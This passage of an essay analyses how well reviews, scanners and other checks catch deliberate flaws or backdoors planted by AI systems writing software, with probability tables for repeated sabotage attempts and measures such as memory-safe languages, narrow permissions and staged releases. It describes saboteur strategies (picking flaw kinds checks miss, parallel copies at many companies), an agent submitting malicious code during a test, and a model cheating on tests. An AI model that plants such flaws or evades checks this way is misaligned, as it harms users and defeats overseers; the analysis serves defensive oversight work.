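This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The attacker can corrupt the answers to a few chosen questions, but corrupting most of the answers would be obvious. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees. They do not assume that the model is honest.

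Judging loans or writing software may not have such a convenient structure. If the correct answers follow a known simple formula, people may have less need for a complicated model, although removing the backdoor can take fewer resources than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real systems.

The 2022 paper discussed other ways to neutralise a backdoor. A client could supply the random numbers used in training, but this protects only a client who already knows which training procedure to use. Training the finished model a little more might destroy the backdoor, but some of the paper's backdoors provably survive this. Adding random noise to each input can help if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes.

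### Ten attempts at 90 percent

In experiments, people, scanners and AI models have often missed flaws, and a saboteur would choose the kinds they miss. But suppose, generously, that the checks have an independent 90 percent chance of catching each deliberate flaw.

Suppose a system makes ten attempts to get a flaw past the checks, and each attempt has an independent 90 percent chance of being caught. The chance that all ten are caught is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so at least one flaw gets through about 65 percent of the time. Someone could reassure the public by quoting only the 90 percent figure, or alarm it by quoting only the 65 percent figure.

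The risk that a flaw gets through depends on what people do after catching one. If they stop using the system after the first catch, a flaw can get through only on the first attempt, so the risk is 10 percent no matter how many more attempts the system would have made. If they repair each flaw and keep using the system, the risk reaches 65 percent after ten attempts and keeps rising.

Most real cases would fall in between, because people will take many deliberate flaws for honest mistakes. Suppose each catch has a 10 percent chance of making them stop using the system. Each attempt then has a 10 percent chance of getting through, a 9 percent chance of ending the system's use and an 81 percent chance of changing nothing. With no limit on attempts, the chance that a flaw gets through before people stop using the system is 10/19, or about 53 percent.

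| Share of catches that end the system's use | Chance a flaw gets through in ten attempts | Chance with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 46% | 53% |
| 0% | 65% | 100% |

A company could therefore reduce its risk a great deal by treating suspicious flaws more seriously, even without improving its checks. But honest authors also leave out conditions and get boundaries wrong, so a company that withdrew a model after every such mistake would soon have no models. Even evidence of misconduct hasn't always ended a model's use. Researchers went on using GPT-5.6 Sol after METR had reported its cheating, though cheating on a test is less serious than planting a backdoor.

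The benefit of stopping after a catch also depends on attempts coming one at a time, but copies of one model can work for ten companies at once. If each copy plants a flaw before anyone catches one, the risk is back to 65 percent. A catch would then help only if the company that found the flaw told the others and they rechecked work they had already accepted.

The attempts may not be independent, either. A 90 percent average could mean that the checks catch nine out of ten kinds of flaw every time and always miss the other kind. A saboteur that picked one kind at random and used it for all ten attempts would have a 10 percent chance of getting every flaw through, and would otherwise get none through. One that tried each kind once would succeed once, unless it was caught and stopped first. One that knew which kind the checks miss would succeed every time.

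A bank could perhaps tolerate a 10 percent risk of a flaw that pays a customer one extra night's interest, but no one should accept that risk for a flaw that could shut down a power grid. To keep the risk below 5 percent over ten attempts without relying on withdrawal, the checks would have to catch each attempt about 99.5 percent of the time, and for 1,000 attempts about 99.995 percent of the time. No check discussed so far has come close to that against flaws designed to evade it.

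### Limiting what a missed flaw can do

Some flaws will get through, so the proposal depends heavily on how much damage they can do. Engineers can limit that damage in several ways, and they have measured how well some of these work.

Memory-safe languages prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. In these languages, a mistake like Heartbleed would normally produce an error instead of leaking passwords. Some of the best evidence comes from Google, which began shifting new code for its Android operating system towards memory-safe languages in 2019, later including Rust. Google reported that Android's memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76 to 35 percent of all Android vulnerabilities. By 2024 their share had fallen to 24 percent.

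Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, which makes sense if flaws disappear from code as it ages. Given the exponentially distributed vulnerability lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, five-year-old code would have about 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Changing the language of new code therefore has the greatest effect.

In 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, found in about five million lines and fixed before release. Some flaws in such new code surely haven't been found yet, but that can't explain a difference of several thousand times.

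Android's overall security improved less. The counts and percentages imply that all reported vulnerabilities fell from about 293 in 2019 to 243 in 2022, so those unrelated to memory safety must have increased, possibly because there was more code or more searching. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting a permission check, and a saboteur writing in Rust would choose a flaw that the language doesn't prevent. A memory-safe language probably wouldn't have prevented most of curl's recent vulnerabilities either.

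Narrow permissions limit the harm from almost any kind of flaw. A video player doesn't need to read a user's email, so an operating system can block it from doing so, and an attacker who takes over the player gains much less. The XZ backdoor was so dangerous partly because some versions of Linux loaded the compression library containing it into the login service, which has full control of the machine.

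In 2018 Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser studied critical Linux vulnerabilities to estimate how much such separation would help. They concluded that an operating system that isolates its parts from one another would have made almost all of them less than critical, and that a design with a formally verified core would have eliminated 40 percent. These figures may be optimistic, because Heiser helped create such a core and the three analyzed the vulnerabilities instead of attacking a working system.

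Permissions can also restrict the AI system that does the work. During AISI's test, an agent submitted malicious code to a public project, which it couldn't have done without internet access. But some work requires broad access. A program that manages a hospital's records has to be able to read them, and no permission setting can prevent it from misusing information it needs.

Releasing software to a few users first is most useful against failures that people notice. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers at once. A bug in its checking software had let the update pass. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its customers and waited an hour or two, the number might have been closer to 85,000. The company later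 adopted staged releases.

Holding software back for a trial period would have done little against Heartbleed, which caused no visible trouble for two years. At the rate developers find flaws in mature projects, a year's trial would expose only about a fifth of the flaws they will eventually fix, and few companies would wait that long for so little. A backdoor triggered by a secret signal could stay inactive through a trial of any length.

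People can also ask for simpler work that is easier to check. Many websites let visitors format comments in Markdown, a basic notation for things like headings and links, rather than in arbitrary web code, which is more flexible but hard to check for harm. A company could similarly require an AI system to write short functions with few connections to the rest of the program. This would help human reviewers, who miss more flaws when a change is spread across many directories.

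Training can make outputs easier or harder to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. Training the model to write solutions that a weaker model could check made them easier for people to judge, but also made the model less accurate. School problems are much simpler than a large program, but the experiment suggests that developers can make outputs easier to check if they accept some loss of accuracy.

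### Will people keep to the limit?

Leike thought that the cost of safety would matter less for an AI system doing alignment research, because it wouldn't compete directly with other systems in a market. That may be true inside a well-funded laboratory, but not at most companies that use AI to write software, because a competitor that checks less can release more.

Skipping a check brings immediate savings, but the resulting harm may take years to appear. A manager who stopped security reviews today would see faster releases this month and might be promoted before most of the resulting flaws were discovered.

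The company that He and colleagues studied shows how a limit can weaken without anyone removing it. As output rose, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, while AI tools reviewed a much larger share. A rule requiring only that a person or a tool review every change would have appeared to be working better than ever.

Software can partly enforce such a limit. Chromium OS requires a review of every change, and many companies configure their systems to reject code that nobody has approved. But these systems can confirm only that somebody clicked a button. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test whether people understood what they approved. Understanding is harder to fake than a click, but the audits would take up engineers' time.

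A regulator could reduce the competitive pressure by imposing the same checks on everyone. Aviation has worked roughly this way for decades and has an excellent safety record, but pressure has weakened its checks too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led new flight-control software to push their noses down. US regulators had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

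AI work would be harder to regulate than aircraft in some ways. An aircraft is a single product that a regulator must approve before it carries passengers, whereas an AI system may make thousands of changes a day inside a company, and outsiders can't see how carefully anyone checked them. A limit that binds only cautious developers also leaves everyone exposed to the risks other developers take. Yudkowsky makes this point about a laboratory that refuses to run its own model because it finds the model dangerous, and a competitor that builds something similar two years later.
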